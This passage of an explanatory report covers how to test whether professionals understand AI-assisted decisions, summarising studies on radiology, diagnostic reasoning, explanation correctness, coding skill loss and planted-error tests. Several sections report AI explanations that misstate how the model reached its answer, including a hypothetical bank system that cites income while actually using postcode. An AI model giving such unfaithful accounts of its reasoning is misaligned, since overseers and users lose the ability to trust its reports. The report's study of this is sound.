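These figures depend on how readily a radiologist recalls people, so researchers usually plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The radiologist rates how suspicious each image looks, and the curve shows, for every possible cut-off, the share of diseased patients rated above it against the share of healthy patients rated above it. The area under the curve is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for a perfect radiologist. A localisation ROC (LROC) curve counts a diseased patient as detected only if the radiologist also marked the right place. A radiologist who recalls everybody detects 100% of diseased patients on an ordinary ROC curve, but on an LROC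 curve they can't exceed the share of cancers they can locate. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* uses LROC for this reason when observers have to search an image for a lesion.

LROC assumes that each image has at most one lesion. When *Assessment of the Carotid Bodies in Magnetic Resonance* applied it to small organs found on both sides of the neck, the researchers had to treat each side as a separate location. Chest X-rays often show several nodules, and free-response ROC, or FROC, allows for any number of marks. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* gives its two measures:

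- The lesion localisation fraction is the number of lesions correctly marked, divided by the total number of lesions.
- The non-lesion localisation fraction is the number of wrong marks, divided by the number of patients.

For example, if 50 patients have 80 nodules between them and a reader correctly marks 60 and makes 25 wrong marks, the first fraction is 0.75 and the second is 0.5. A patient with five nodules counts five times as much as a patient with one, so some researchers weight the lesions to make every patient count equally.

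The scorer also has to decide how close a mark must be to count. In the microcalcification study, it had to fall within the radius of the cancer. *Investigation of viewing procedures for interpretation of breast tomosynthesis image volumes*, which used layered breast scans, accepted marks up to 1.5 degrees of visual angle beyond the lesion's edge and up to three slices above or below it. A looser limit gives more credit for luck. If the accepted area covered a tenth of the breast, about one blind mark in ten would land inside it. The invented radiologist's eight misplaced marks would then suggest about nine blind marks in all, one of them lucky, and perhaps 76 cancers that she really saw.

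Other professions can easily use the same idea. A lawyer can highlight the words in a contract that decide the question, and a loan analyst can circle the line in the bank statement. These marks are quick to score and give raters little to disagree about. But a location is only part of a reason, since a radiologist can mark the right shadow and be wrong about what makes it suspicious. If the AI's marks are on the screen, she can also copy a correct one.

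### Why written reasons can mislead

Copying is a bigger problem with written answers, because chatbots write good ones. In a late 2023 trial, Goh and colleagues randomly gave half of their physicians access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, along with the usual reference sources. The other half had only the usual sources. The median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which, as Sánchez points out, rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

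The researchers also ran the cases through GPT-4 alone three times, and its answers had a median score of 92%. A physician who pasted in those answers would therefore probably have outscored most colleagues on a test of diagnostic reasoning without reasoning about the cases. The raters would not have noticed, because they did not know who had used GPT-4.

The physicians clearly did not copy everything, or their scores would have been closer to 92%. But the scores cannot show which reasons were their own. Two physicians might both have written that a normal blood test counted against an infection, one because she noticed it and the other because he read it in the chat. The researchers saved the chat transcripts, which could help distinguish these cases, but the article reports only that all 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used the chatbot.

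The trial aimed to find out whether access to GPT-4 improved physicians' work, so it made sense to score the work they produced with it. A follow-up trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, gave clinicians a version of GPT-4 customised for collaboration and scored them on the same kind of questions. These scores measure how a clinician and a chatbot perform together, so an employer who wants to know what the clinician understands has to test them without the chatbot.

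Even then, a good answer shows only that the doctor understands now. She may have accepted the AI's diagnosis and worked out the reasons only when asked. This may not matter much for finding out who could handle the next patient, but it does for finding out how she made the original decision.

Written answers can also make people seem to understand less than they do. An experienced nurse may recognise that a patient is getting worse but struggle to say how she knows, while a fluent colleague writes a convincing paragraph about the wrong thing. The main reason to include altered cases in the key is that they require a correct decision, so the nurse can show what she knows without explaining it and her colleague can't rely on his writing.

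### Why people cannot rate their own understanding

People tend to be poor judges of how well they understand their decisions, so asking them is unreliable, though it would take much less work than testing them. Psychologists call one version of this problem the illusion of explanatory depth. People who feel sure that they know how a zip or a flush toilet works often lower their rating after they try to explain it step by step. Their feeling of understanding comes partly from familiarity with the object.

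Explanations from AI can produce the same feeling. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked lay people online whether the fat content of plates of food was above a given percentage. A simulated AI recommended answers and was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either listed the main ingredients it had identified or showed similar plates with known fat content. People preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, but they were better at recognising the AI's errors when they saw the similar plates. A company that used a satisfaction survey to choose between the two designs would have picked the worse one for catching mistakes.

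Preferences also depended on the task. In a companion experiment, lay people who had to predict the AI's decisions preferred and trusted the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias.

More recent studies compare people's scores with what they think they scored. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarises two by Fernandes and colleagues, published in 2026, in which 246 and 452 participants answered logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with or without an AI chatbot. In the first study, people with AI scored about 3 points higher than a normal baseline but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Weak performers without AI usually overestimate themselves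 the most, but this pattern flattened or disappeared when people used AI, so an employer could not assume that the best performers judged themselves most accurately.

Overestimating your score is not quite the same as overestimating your understanding. The participants also were not professionals making decisions in their own field, and a radiologist who regularly sees biopsy results may judge herself more accurately. But *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a similar result in education. Students who practised with unrestricted access to a chatbot did worse in a later exam without it and did not recognise the decline.

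One likely cause is fluent prose. Koch describes an experiment with 301 participants in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. He suggests that people mistake reading a fluent explanation for understanding it. He also cites research in which explanations helped people judge themselves more accurately by showing where their reasoning differed from the model's. So whether an explanation makes people overconfident depends on what it contains.

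Self-ratings are still useful alongside a real score. Suppose the bank asks each analyst to predict their score out of 8. An analyst who predicts 2 and gets 2 knows that they need help. An analyst who predicts 8 and gets 0 is the most likely to send the applicant a letter about debts the applicant paid off years ago.

### What 20 professionals understood about their own work

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, questioned 20 professionals at one large technology company about work they had done earlier in the same session with an AI agent, a program that carries out many steps of a task by itself. Five of the professionals were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. Microsoft funded the research and employs several of the paper's authors.

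The participants had 30 minutes to build a prototype that would predict which employees were likely to leave a company. The task was a real hiring exercise, for which job applicants had several days and no AI. The participants used GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The dataset described how employees worked but did not record whether anyone had left, so it lacked the outcome the prototype was supposed to predict. The written instructions mentioned this gap and told participants to deal with it, for example by simulating the missing data.

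If a participant just gave the agent the instructions, it typically made a circular error. It might label employees who worked late and had few meetings as having "left", then train a model to predict who left from their late hours and meetings. Such a model only relearns the rule the agent made up, so it shows nothing about who actually leaves, even though its accuracy is around 90% or higher.

Afterwards, the researchers scored what each participant knew about five things:

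- which model they had ended up with
- how they or the agent had constructed the missing information
- which data the model used to make its predictions
- whether the original dataset recorded who had left
- whether the model was circular.

A correct answer earned 2 points and a partly correct one earned 1. The researchers left out questions about stages that a participant had not reached, and excluded two people who had barely started. They classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on their self-reported experience and confidence in data science. The experts were the five data scientists, two product managers and a software engineer.

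| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average understanding score | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain which data their model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Average score for the validity of the work | 59% | 50% |
| Trained models with the circular error | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

The averages don't show how widely the experts' scores varied. Some experts had the highest scores in the study, but three of the eight scored zero. No novice scored above 60%. The experts who understood little had left almost everything to the AI. One, a data scientist with more than ten years' experience, divided the work among three additional agents and ran out of time before he could review the result. A manager therefore could not have used job titles or experience to tell who understood the analysis.

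The manager also couldn't have judged understanding by who finished the work. The seven participants who scored in the upper half of the range for understanding completed 30% of their work on average, while the other 11 completed 76%. Two designers finished everything but scored zero for understanding, and one data scientist got full marks for understanding but finished an eighth of the work. Participants who made more of the decisions themselves, for instance by working in small steps, tended to understand more (a correlation of 0.73) and finish less.

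Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 made the circular error without noticing it. Asking the AI to check itself did not help the two participants who tried it and completed the task. The AI model that helped the researchers grade the work also sometimes missed the error. Human graders had to correct 15 of its 160 scores, mostly on this point.

Confidence was a poor guide to the quality of the work here too. Participants who had trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their results, but their work was no more complete or valid. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved in the task than they had said people needed to be, and none was more involved. That comparison is a little unfair, because the novices had answered with their usual work in mind and this task was unfamiliar.

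Before answering the five questions, the participants spent 30 minutes without AI looking for flaws in a plan and an analysis that the researchers had prepared. Fourteen of the 20 noticed that the plan or the analysis left out employees who never used the software being studied. But nobody noticed that the analysis had found almost no relationship between the things it compared and didn't mention this in its conclusions. Participants could find the first flaw by reading the text, but to find the second they had to compare the text with the numbers. A "spot the flaw" question should include at least one flaw of the second kind, because otherwise it will mostly test how carefully people read.

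Ma and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for larger studies to test. A study of twenty people from one company, with half an hour each, can't show how common these problems are. Understanding could also be the cause of involvement rather than its result, since people who understand data science may be more willing to stay in control. The participants had to think aloud as they worked, which Buçinca and colleagues found may lead people to make more effort than usual, so understanding might be even lower in an ordinary office.

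The five questions also have weaknesses. Three mainly test whether people remember what they built, and none asks about an altered case or about evidence that would change the conclusion. The paper reports how well raters agreed on other judgments but not on the understanding scores, so it is hard to know whether other raters would have reached the same 51% and 22%. When two raters scored how much each participant had delegated, they gave the same rating only half the time, though they were never more than one level apart on a five-level scale (weighted kappa 0.65).

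The experiment's biggest limitation as evidence about right answers for wrong reasons is that most of the answers were wrong. The two designers who finished everything without understanding it did not produce a correct analysis. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can finish work they don't understand than that they can get it right. The closest examples of getting it right without understanding are two novices whose models avoided the circular error, though neither showed any sign of knowing there was an error to avoid.

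## Testing understanding when the AI's advice is correct

Most of the answers in Ma and colleagues' experiment were wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by making sure that the AI's advice is always correct. Anyone who follows the advice then gets the right answer, so researchers need another way to find differences in understanding. They can pair the correct advice with a wrong explanation and see what people learn from it, or they can give people an unaided test, with new cases and no AI.

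### How the two designs work

A law firm could use both designs to find out what its junior lawyers learn from a contract-review program. It would need some old contracts on which its senior lawyers agree about both the answer and the reason. For the wrong-explanation design, the firm would then:

1. divide the juniors at random into four groups
2. ask everyone to judge the same clauses, with no AI, with correct advice alone, with correct advice and the correct reason, or with correct advice and a wrong reason
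3. compare the groups' answers and the reasons they give.

A wrong reason might be that a clause lasts too long, when the real problem is that it covers too wide an area. Three of the groups see identical advice, so apart from chance, any difference among them comes from the explanations. If juniors given wrong reasons do worse than juniors given correct ones, the wrong reasons may have done harm, or they may have had no effect while the correct ones helped. Comparing both groups with the one given advice alone helps distinguish these possibilities.

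Accuracy can be a misleading measure of understanding in this design. A junior who spots a bad reason may stop trusting the program and reject its correct advice, which lowers her score even though she understood more than her colleagues. A junior who never reads the explanations will seem unaffected by them. The result also depends on how convincingly the research team writes the wrong reasons. The firm should use closed cases and tell everyone afterwards which reasons were false.

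An unaided test is simpler. The firm tests the juniors, lets some of them work with the program for a while, and then tests everyone without it on clauses they haven't seen. The scores measure what people can do alone, but a junior may score low because they never learned the law, forgot it, learned a false rule, or didn't try very hard. Juniors who worked without the program have also had more practice at deciding for themselves, so any difference in scores may partly reflect that practice.

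### Lay people and architectural styles

Spitzer and colleagues combined the two designs in an online experiment with 160 lay people in August 2024. The participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, so someone who guessed would get a third right. They read a short description of each style and classified six photographs alone. They were then split into four groups of 40 and classified twelve more, followed by a final six without any help. At the end they described each style in their own words. The session took about 15 minutes.

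The advice came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and the researchers checked that it was correct. For the wrong-explanation group, they prompted the model to justify its correct answer with features of the other styles. For instance, the advice might correctly label a building Art Nouveau but cite symmetry typical of Georgian houses. The explanations mentioned only features visible in the photograph, so participants couldn't catch the mistake by checking whether the feature was there. They could, however, reopen the descriptions of the styles.

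The figures in brackets are each group's difference from the no-AI group in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| | No AI | Advice only | Correct explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with help | 60.8% | 87.9% (+27.1) | 92.5% (+31.7) | 86.0% (+25.2) |
| Accuracy in the unaided test | 51.3% | 65.4% (+14.2) | 72.5% (+21.3) | 63.3% (+12.1) |
| Score for describing the styles | 57.2% | 62.4% (+5.2) | 60.0% (+2.8) | 54.6% (−2.6) |

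Because the advice was always correct, every error in the three AI groups was a false override. The false override rate was 7.5% with correct explanations, 12.1% with advice alone and 14.0% with wrong explanations. Some people in the last group may have noticed that the reasons didn't fit, but nobody asked them whether they had.

The group given wrong explanations beat the no-AI group in the unaided test but described the styles slightly less well. This looks like right answers for the wrong reasons, and Spitzer and colleagues interpret it that way. They conclude that wrong explanations damage people's ability both to do the task alone and to reason about it.

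### Did the wrong explanations do harm?

The evidence that wrong explanations impair people's ability to do the task alone is weak. In the 2024 version of their paper, Spitzer and colleagues reported that people with wrong explanations did significantly worse in the unaided test than people with correct ones (p = 0.043). But they made several comparisons, which makes a significant result by luck more likely, and after correction for this the p-value rose to 0.085. The version published in November 2025 reports that the data do not support the hypothesis, although its abstract still says that wrong explanations impaired "procedural knowledge", the paper's term for being able to do the task.

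The groups also started at different levels. The published version reports how much each group improved between the first six photographs and the last six, which implies that the correct-explanation group started at about 58.8% and the wrong-explanation group at about 52.1%. So nearly 7 points of the final 9-point gap existed before anyone saw an explanation. Chance could easily account for the starting difference and for much of the final one.

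Improvement is therefore the fairer measure. People with advice alone improved by 13.8 points and people with correct explanations by 13.7, so by this measure even correct explanations did not help people learn more than the advice alone. People with wrong explanations improved by 11.2 points, and the no-AI group got worse by 2.9. Each group gave 240 answers in the unaided test, so the difference between correct and wrong explanations comes to about six answers.

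People who saw wrong explanations probably still learned something because the advice itself was correct. Someone who sees twelve buildings, each with the right label, can pick up what the styles look like even if the explanations are wrong. The advantage over the no-AI group is fairly convincing, although the paper's own test could not have detected it because it was a one-sided test for harm. An ordinary two-sided test of the same figures would give a p-value of about 0.03.

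Spitzer and colleagues also point out that the wrong-explanation group's accuracy fell the most when the AI was removed. It fell by 22.7 points, compared with 22.5 for the advice-only group and 20.0 for the correct-explanation group. The AI had raised all three groups' accuracy to around 90%, so they could have fallen this far without losing any knowledge. Even the no-AI group's accuracy fell by 9.6 points, perhaps because the last photographs were harder or people were getting tired.

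The evidence of worse reasoning is somewhat stronger. The wrong-explanation group described the styles significantly less well than the advice-only group, even after correction (p = 0.046), but not significantly less well than the correct-explanation group or the no-AI group. If the one significant difference is real, a wrong explanation is worse than none. But it amounts to no more than 0.4 of a point on a scale from 0 to 5, and ChatGPT did the scoring. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human coders (an intraclass correlation of 0.755, where 1 is perfect agreement), but quirks in its scoring could still affect a difference this small.

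A bigger problem is that nobody asked the participants why they had classified any particular building as they did. Their descriptions show how well each person knew the three styles in general, but not who got a particular building right for a wrong reason, so the data don't fully support the comparison with Clever Hans. A firm that repeats the experiment should ask participants for their reasons in at least some cases.

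These results don't show that wrong explanations are harmless. With 40 people in each group and six photographs per person, the true difference in unaided accuracy between people given correct explanations and those given wrong ones could plausibly be from about −1 to 20 points. The participants were also beginners. An experienced architect would probably reject a Georgian justification for an Art Nouveau house, but a professional given a subtler false reason might absorb it more readily than a beginner would.

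Researchers have begun to include people with more expertise. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, asked 136 people with varying knowledge of birds to identify species from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's advice and explanation. Because people answered alone first, the researchers could see which decisions the AI changed. Whether the explanation was correct affected how well people relied on the advice and how accurately they identified birds with it. The experiment did not test what people understood about birds afterwards.

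### How correct an explanation has to be

Real explanations are often partly right. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied how correct an explanation was and asked people for the rule behind the answers. The experiment therefore comes closer to counting right answers given for the wrong reasons.

Researchers recruited 200 people with university degrees online and showed them wiggly lines on a graph, which a simulated AI had sorted into class A or class B. A line belonged to class A if a particular short stretch of it contained a peak, and to class B if that stretch contained a valley. The rest of the line also had random peaks and valleys, so people could not easily find the right stretch by eye. A heat map showed where to look. It covered exactly the right stretch for one group, but for the others the researchers shifted it sideways so that only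 85%, 70% or 55% of the heat map overlapped that stretch.

Participants practised on 20 lines and saw the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted its answer for 20 more lines, with the heat map still on screen but no feedback. Someone who guessed would get about half right.

| Heat map in the right place | Average accuracy | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
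| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Prediction accuracy was clearly lower at 70% than at 100%, and was close to guessing at both 70% and 55%. It is unclear from the experiment whether accuracy was lower at 85% than at 100%. The averages don't show that, in the group with perfect heat maps, many people predicted very well while many others did barely better than chance. Shifting the heat map mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to do the task.

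In the group with perfect heat maps, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI was using, 12 of the 23 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one, such as the overall trend of the line, and 2 named none. So nearly half of the people who reliably got the right answer did not give the right reason. By contrast, 12 of the 14 people who named the right rule predicted well.

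Some of the nine may have understood more than they could say. An abstract pattern is hard to describe in a sentence or two, and Baer and colleagues suggest that some people had learned to use the heat map without being able to state the rule. Two coders judged the answers independently and agreed on 86.5% of them before discussion (kappa 0.745), so careless scoring is unlikely to explain the whole result. An altered case would help to show what a participant understood. If a participant says that the AI uses the overall trend, a researcher could reverse the trend and leave the peak unchanged. A participant who believed the AI used the trend would then change their answer.

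People were poor judges of their own understanding here too. With perfect heat maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the heat maps were 70% right, 40% still agreed, and when they were 55% right, 37% did, even though hardly anyone in those two groups could name the rule.

Poor explanations did much more damage here than in the architecture experiment, probably because participants had little else to go on. A beginner can compare a written description with the many clues in a photograph of a building, but the lines were nearly useless without the heat map, even with 20 practice answers. Most professionals have other evidence, which should give them some protection. That protection is weakest when they can't see the evidence for themselves, such as when a cancer barely shows on a mammogram.

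### When the AI's own reasons are faulty

The simulated AI in that experiment always followed the true rule, so a heat map that was right about the AI was also right about the line. With a real system, an explanation can be true of the case but not describe what produced the answer, or it can accurately describe what produced the answer even when that isn't a sound reason for it.

Suppose a bank's AI system recommends refusing a loan because of a pattern involving the applicant's postcode, but its written explanation is that his income is too low for the repayments. If his income really is too low, an analyst who reads this has a sound reason to refuse the loan but a false idea of how the system works. She will not expect it to refuse a well-paid applicant from the same street. An explanation that mentioned the postcode would give her a bad reason to refuse anyone, but it would show her that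 the system needs fixing.

This matters for language models because they generate explanations in the same way as any other text. Randl and colleagues (2024), cited by Spitzer and colleagues, found that these explanations often do not reflect how the model reached its answer. Baer and colleagues note that some methods of producing heat maps also fail to reflect the model accurately, and that different methods can give conflicting results for the same model.

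AI tools also give explanations that are wrong about the case outside experiments, such as the misplaced marks at Johns Hopkins. A radiologist there who accepted every warning and every mark would have had a false reason for 13 of 188 correct decisions (7%).

An employer can estimate the same number for any system that gives reasons. The employer takes a sample of cases in which the advice was correct, and experienced staff score the explanations against the evidence in the file, using the scoring key they would use for a person. If the advice is right in 90 of 100 cases but the reason is false in 18 of those 90, staff who copy both will be right for a false reason in a fifth of their correct decisions, which the system's accuracy score would not show.

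The effect of mixing correct and wrong explanations is less clear. In the architecture experiment, each person saw either only correct explanations or only wrong ones, which Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. A professional who sees one wrong explanation in five might learn to check them all, or might come to trust them because most are correct.

### Software developers without their assistant

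The experiments so far tested members of the public on tasks unrelated to their jobs. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave an unaided test to 52 software developers, most of them working professionally or freelance. All had used the programming language Python for more than a year, and most had written code for at least seven years. Both researchers did the work at Anthropic, which sells AI assistants, including Claude, of the kind that the experiment reflects poorly on.

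The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as print a running timer while other code executes. Half the developers had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both programs if asked. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as they could. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors in code, work out what a piece of code does, and explain the ideas behind the library.

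The developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01). The paper calls this a 17% difference, though 4.15 is closer to 15% of 27. The AI users did not finish significantly faster on average, but all of them completed the second program, whereas 4 of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time. Someone who looked only at the finished programs could not have guessed that the AI users understood less of their work.

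The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which is perhaps the most worrying part of the result for anyone who has to check AI-written code. Developers without AI had run into more errors while they worked and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them what Trio's errors look like. They also had higher average scores at every level of experience, so experience did not clearly protect the developers who used AI.

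Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked questions about concepts, and wrote and fixed the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
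| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with a question or two, then had the AI write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking the AI to find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The two developers who had the AI write the code and then questioned it scored more than twice as well as the four who just accepted it, and took less than five minutes longer. This is weak evidence for telling staff to ask more questions, because the groups are tiny and the developers chose how to work. People who are curious or already good at programming may ask better questions and do better in quizzes. The random assignment supports the claim that access to AI lowered scores on average, but not that any particular habit would have prevented it.

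The developers took the quiz right after the work, so it measured what they learned in one session, not what they would know after a month with Trio. They were also earning a flat $150 and hurrying through an exercise, whereas a developer who expects to maintain the code for years has more reason to understand it. On the other hand, GPT-4o is an old model, and newer coding agents do far more of the work unprompted. Shen and Tamkin expect such agents to reduce learning further because people no longer have to think about what to ask.

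Some evidence comes from other kinds of work. Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI enabled consultants without technical training to do data science tasks. The consultants lost this ability when they no longer had the AI, which Wiles and colleagues compare to an exoskeleton. The consultants may have produced good analyses without learning to do data science themselves.

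### Keeping an unaided test fair

Shen and Tamkin ran four trial versions before the main experiment, and the problems in those trials are a useful warning to any employer planning a similar test.

In the first version, 35% of the developers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. An explicit warning only reduced this to about 25%, and some people also used AI for the quiz. The researchers had to switch recruitment platforms and check screen recordings. An employer who emails staff a test and trusts them not to use AI will probably get some answers written by ChatGPT.

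In the third version, people scrolled between questions and found the answer to one in the wording of another, so the researchers spread the quiz over several pages. In the fourth, developers without AI lost time on Python details unrelated to Trio, such as how to format text. The researchers added hints about these details because otherwise the experiment would have measured the wrong skill. A law firm could make the same mistake by taking away a research tool and then testing whether juniors remember case names.

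Excluding participants can also skew the comparison. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened in its first experiment, in which members of the public solved fraction problems with or without AI. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions, but people with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it. The no-AI group therefore lost more of its weakest members and was bound to look better afterwards.

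The same thing could easily happen at work. If a hospital tests only trainees who passed their first-year assessments, and some passed with the help of AI, the AI users will include weaker trainees than those who passed without it. The remedy is a short test without AI before the experiment begins, which Liu and colleagues used in their next two experiments.

### When people stop trying

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people in the United States for the three experiments. Their AI assistant used GPT-5 and already had the solution to each problem, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After about 10 minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on their answers, and mistakes carried no penalty, so a skipped problem suggests the person didn't want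 to try.

| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the fractions test, the gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6 after the researchers corrected for the unfair exclusions. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping no longer was. In the reading comprehension test, the groups differed significantly on both measures.

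People who had used AI skipped more problems, but this apparently explains only part of their lower scores. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that they also did worse on the problems they attempted, by about 12, 4 and 7 points.

As with the developers, how people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for people who asked for hints and 77% for people who never had AI. Those who asked for answers had done about as well as everyone else in the initial test, but they chose their own approach and may simply have cared less about the task. Liu and colleagues do not claim cause and effect here.

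These results don't transfer directly to professionals. An engineer who skips a calculation has to explain why to someone, whereas a participant in a paid online survey usually doesn't. The mild annoyance of losing an assistant partway through a survey may also fade by the next morning, and the researchers tested people only in the first few minutes after the AI was removed. But the experiments show that a poor score on an unaided test can partly reflect low effort, so many blank or hasty answers are not enough for an employer to conclude that staff have lost their skills.

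### Never learning and forgetting

The adults in the fraction experiments had learned fractions at school, and those who stayed in the second experiment had solved at least one fraction problem alone a few minutes earlier. They are unlikely to have forgotten how fractions work in a quarter of an hour. The developers had never seen Trio before, so they had no existing skill with it to lose. Neither the fraction experiments nor the Trio experiment shows what happens to professionals who have a skill and stop using it for years, as an endoscopist who works with AI might.

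Forgetting something and never learning it call for different responses. A radiologist who has forgotten something can probably recover it with practice, and may remember enough to know that she has forgotten it. A trainee who never learned it has no such memory, and may assume the AI's reasons are the ones the profession uses. Ke and colleagues call this problem "never-skilling" in a 2026 article on medical education, cited by Liu and colleagues.

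An employer can usually tell these problems apart by testing AI users more than once without AI and comparing their results with those of similar people who don't use it.

| What happened | Before using AI | After months of using AI | Similar people without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Low score | Still low | Score rises |
| Learned a false rule | Low score | Wrong in the same way each time | Score rises |
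| Forgot | High score | Score falls | Score stays high |
| Stopped trying | High score | Score falls, with many blank or hasty answers | Score stays high |

A second attempt can help identify people who stopped trying. If their scores recover the next day, when they know the AI will be absent and the result counts, they still have the skill. Someone who has forgotten the skill will improve more slowly, with practice.

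Employers are most likely to lack the first column, because few test their staff before introducing a new tool. Records of how people use AI can't replace it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that such records are much better at showing people using skills they already have than at showing whether they are forming new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. If a firm's junior lawyers produce good contracts with AI, the firm therefore can't tell from the contracts, or from the chat logs alone, whether it is training the senior lawyers it will need in ten years. It could start to find out by giving this year's recruits an hour-long test before they get access to the AI.

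## Testing with planted errors and contrary evidence

An unaided test shows what people can do without AI, but most of them will keep using it, so their employer also needs to know whether they notice when it is wrong. Waiting for real mistakes takes a long time, because a good system makes few of them and the ones staff accept may go unnoticed. A tester can speed this up with planted errors, which are pieces of wrong AI advice inserted on purpose to see whether anyone catches them. The tester can also show people results that contradict the AI and see whether they change their minds.

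### Running the test

Suppose a structural engineering firm uses an AI system that marks each beam in a design as strong enough or too weak, with a short explanation. To find out how well its engineers check these answers, the firm could:

1. choose 40 beams from finished projects, for which senior engineers agree on both the answer and the reason
2. keep the system's correct advice for 30 of them and write wrong advice for the other 10
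3. give the engineers their usual drawings, tools and deadlines
4. record whether each engineer accepts the advice, what answer they give, and why
5. ask them to decide some of the cases again without the AI
6. show them the planted errors and explain the correct answers.

Planted errors should resemble mistakes that the system really makes, so the best source is a log of past corrections. For example, the system might once have treated a library storeroom as an office and so underestimated the weight on the floor. An engineer can catch this by reading the drawing, whereas an error that makes a beam a hundred times too strong tests only whether the engineer is paying attention.

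A firm without a log can run the system on old designs and collect the mistakes it makes. *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used a similar method for an experiment with teachers. The researchers worked out plausible grading mistakes with a group of educators and other specialists, then had ChatGPT-4o grade the exercises to check that it made mistakes like these.

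Wrong advice must also match the correct advice in length and tone. If the planted explanations are shorter or clumsier than the real ones, an engineer can catch them all without knowing anything about beams.

One error in four is probably far more than the engineers would meet at work. Someone who spots two errors in the first hour may start checking everything, so the test can make people look more careful than they usually are. Dratsch and colleagues began their mammography experiment with only correct suggestions to make the system seem credible, but wrong ones were common after that. Sánchez also points out that the AI in the mammography experiment was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not to a product they use every day.

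The firm should tell its engineers that it sometimes runs such tests, without saying when. It should use finished projects because an error planted in live work could end up in a building. Step 6 matters because an engineer who accepted a false explanation may otherwise apply it to the next real beam.

### Why both rates are needed

An engineer who rejects everything the AI recommends has a perfect catch rate, so the firm also needs to know the false override rate.

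Suppose two engineers each reject 6 of the 10 planted errors. One also rejects 3 of the 30 correct answers, and the other rejects 12.

| | Careful engineer | Suspicious engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% |
| False override rate | 10% | 40% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy at work, if the AI is right 90% of the time | 87% | 60% |

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is a measure from psychology of how well someone can tell two things apart, in this case wrong advice and correct advice:

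d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. For the careful engineer, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53. For the suspicious engineer, z(60%) is again 0.25 but z(40%) is −0.25, so d′ is only 0.25 + 0.25, or about 0.5. Someone who rejects wrong and correct advice equally often has a d′ of 0, however many errors they catch.

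In the tutoring experiment by Chen and colleagues, the trained tutors had a higher catch rate than the lay people but also a higher false override rate, and d′ comes to about 0.4 for both groups. The tutors were more willing to disagree with the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong.

Experts sometimes rely too little on AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. A hospital that rewarded its radiologists only for catching planted errors could lead them to rely on AI even less.

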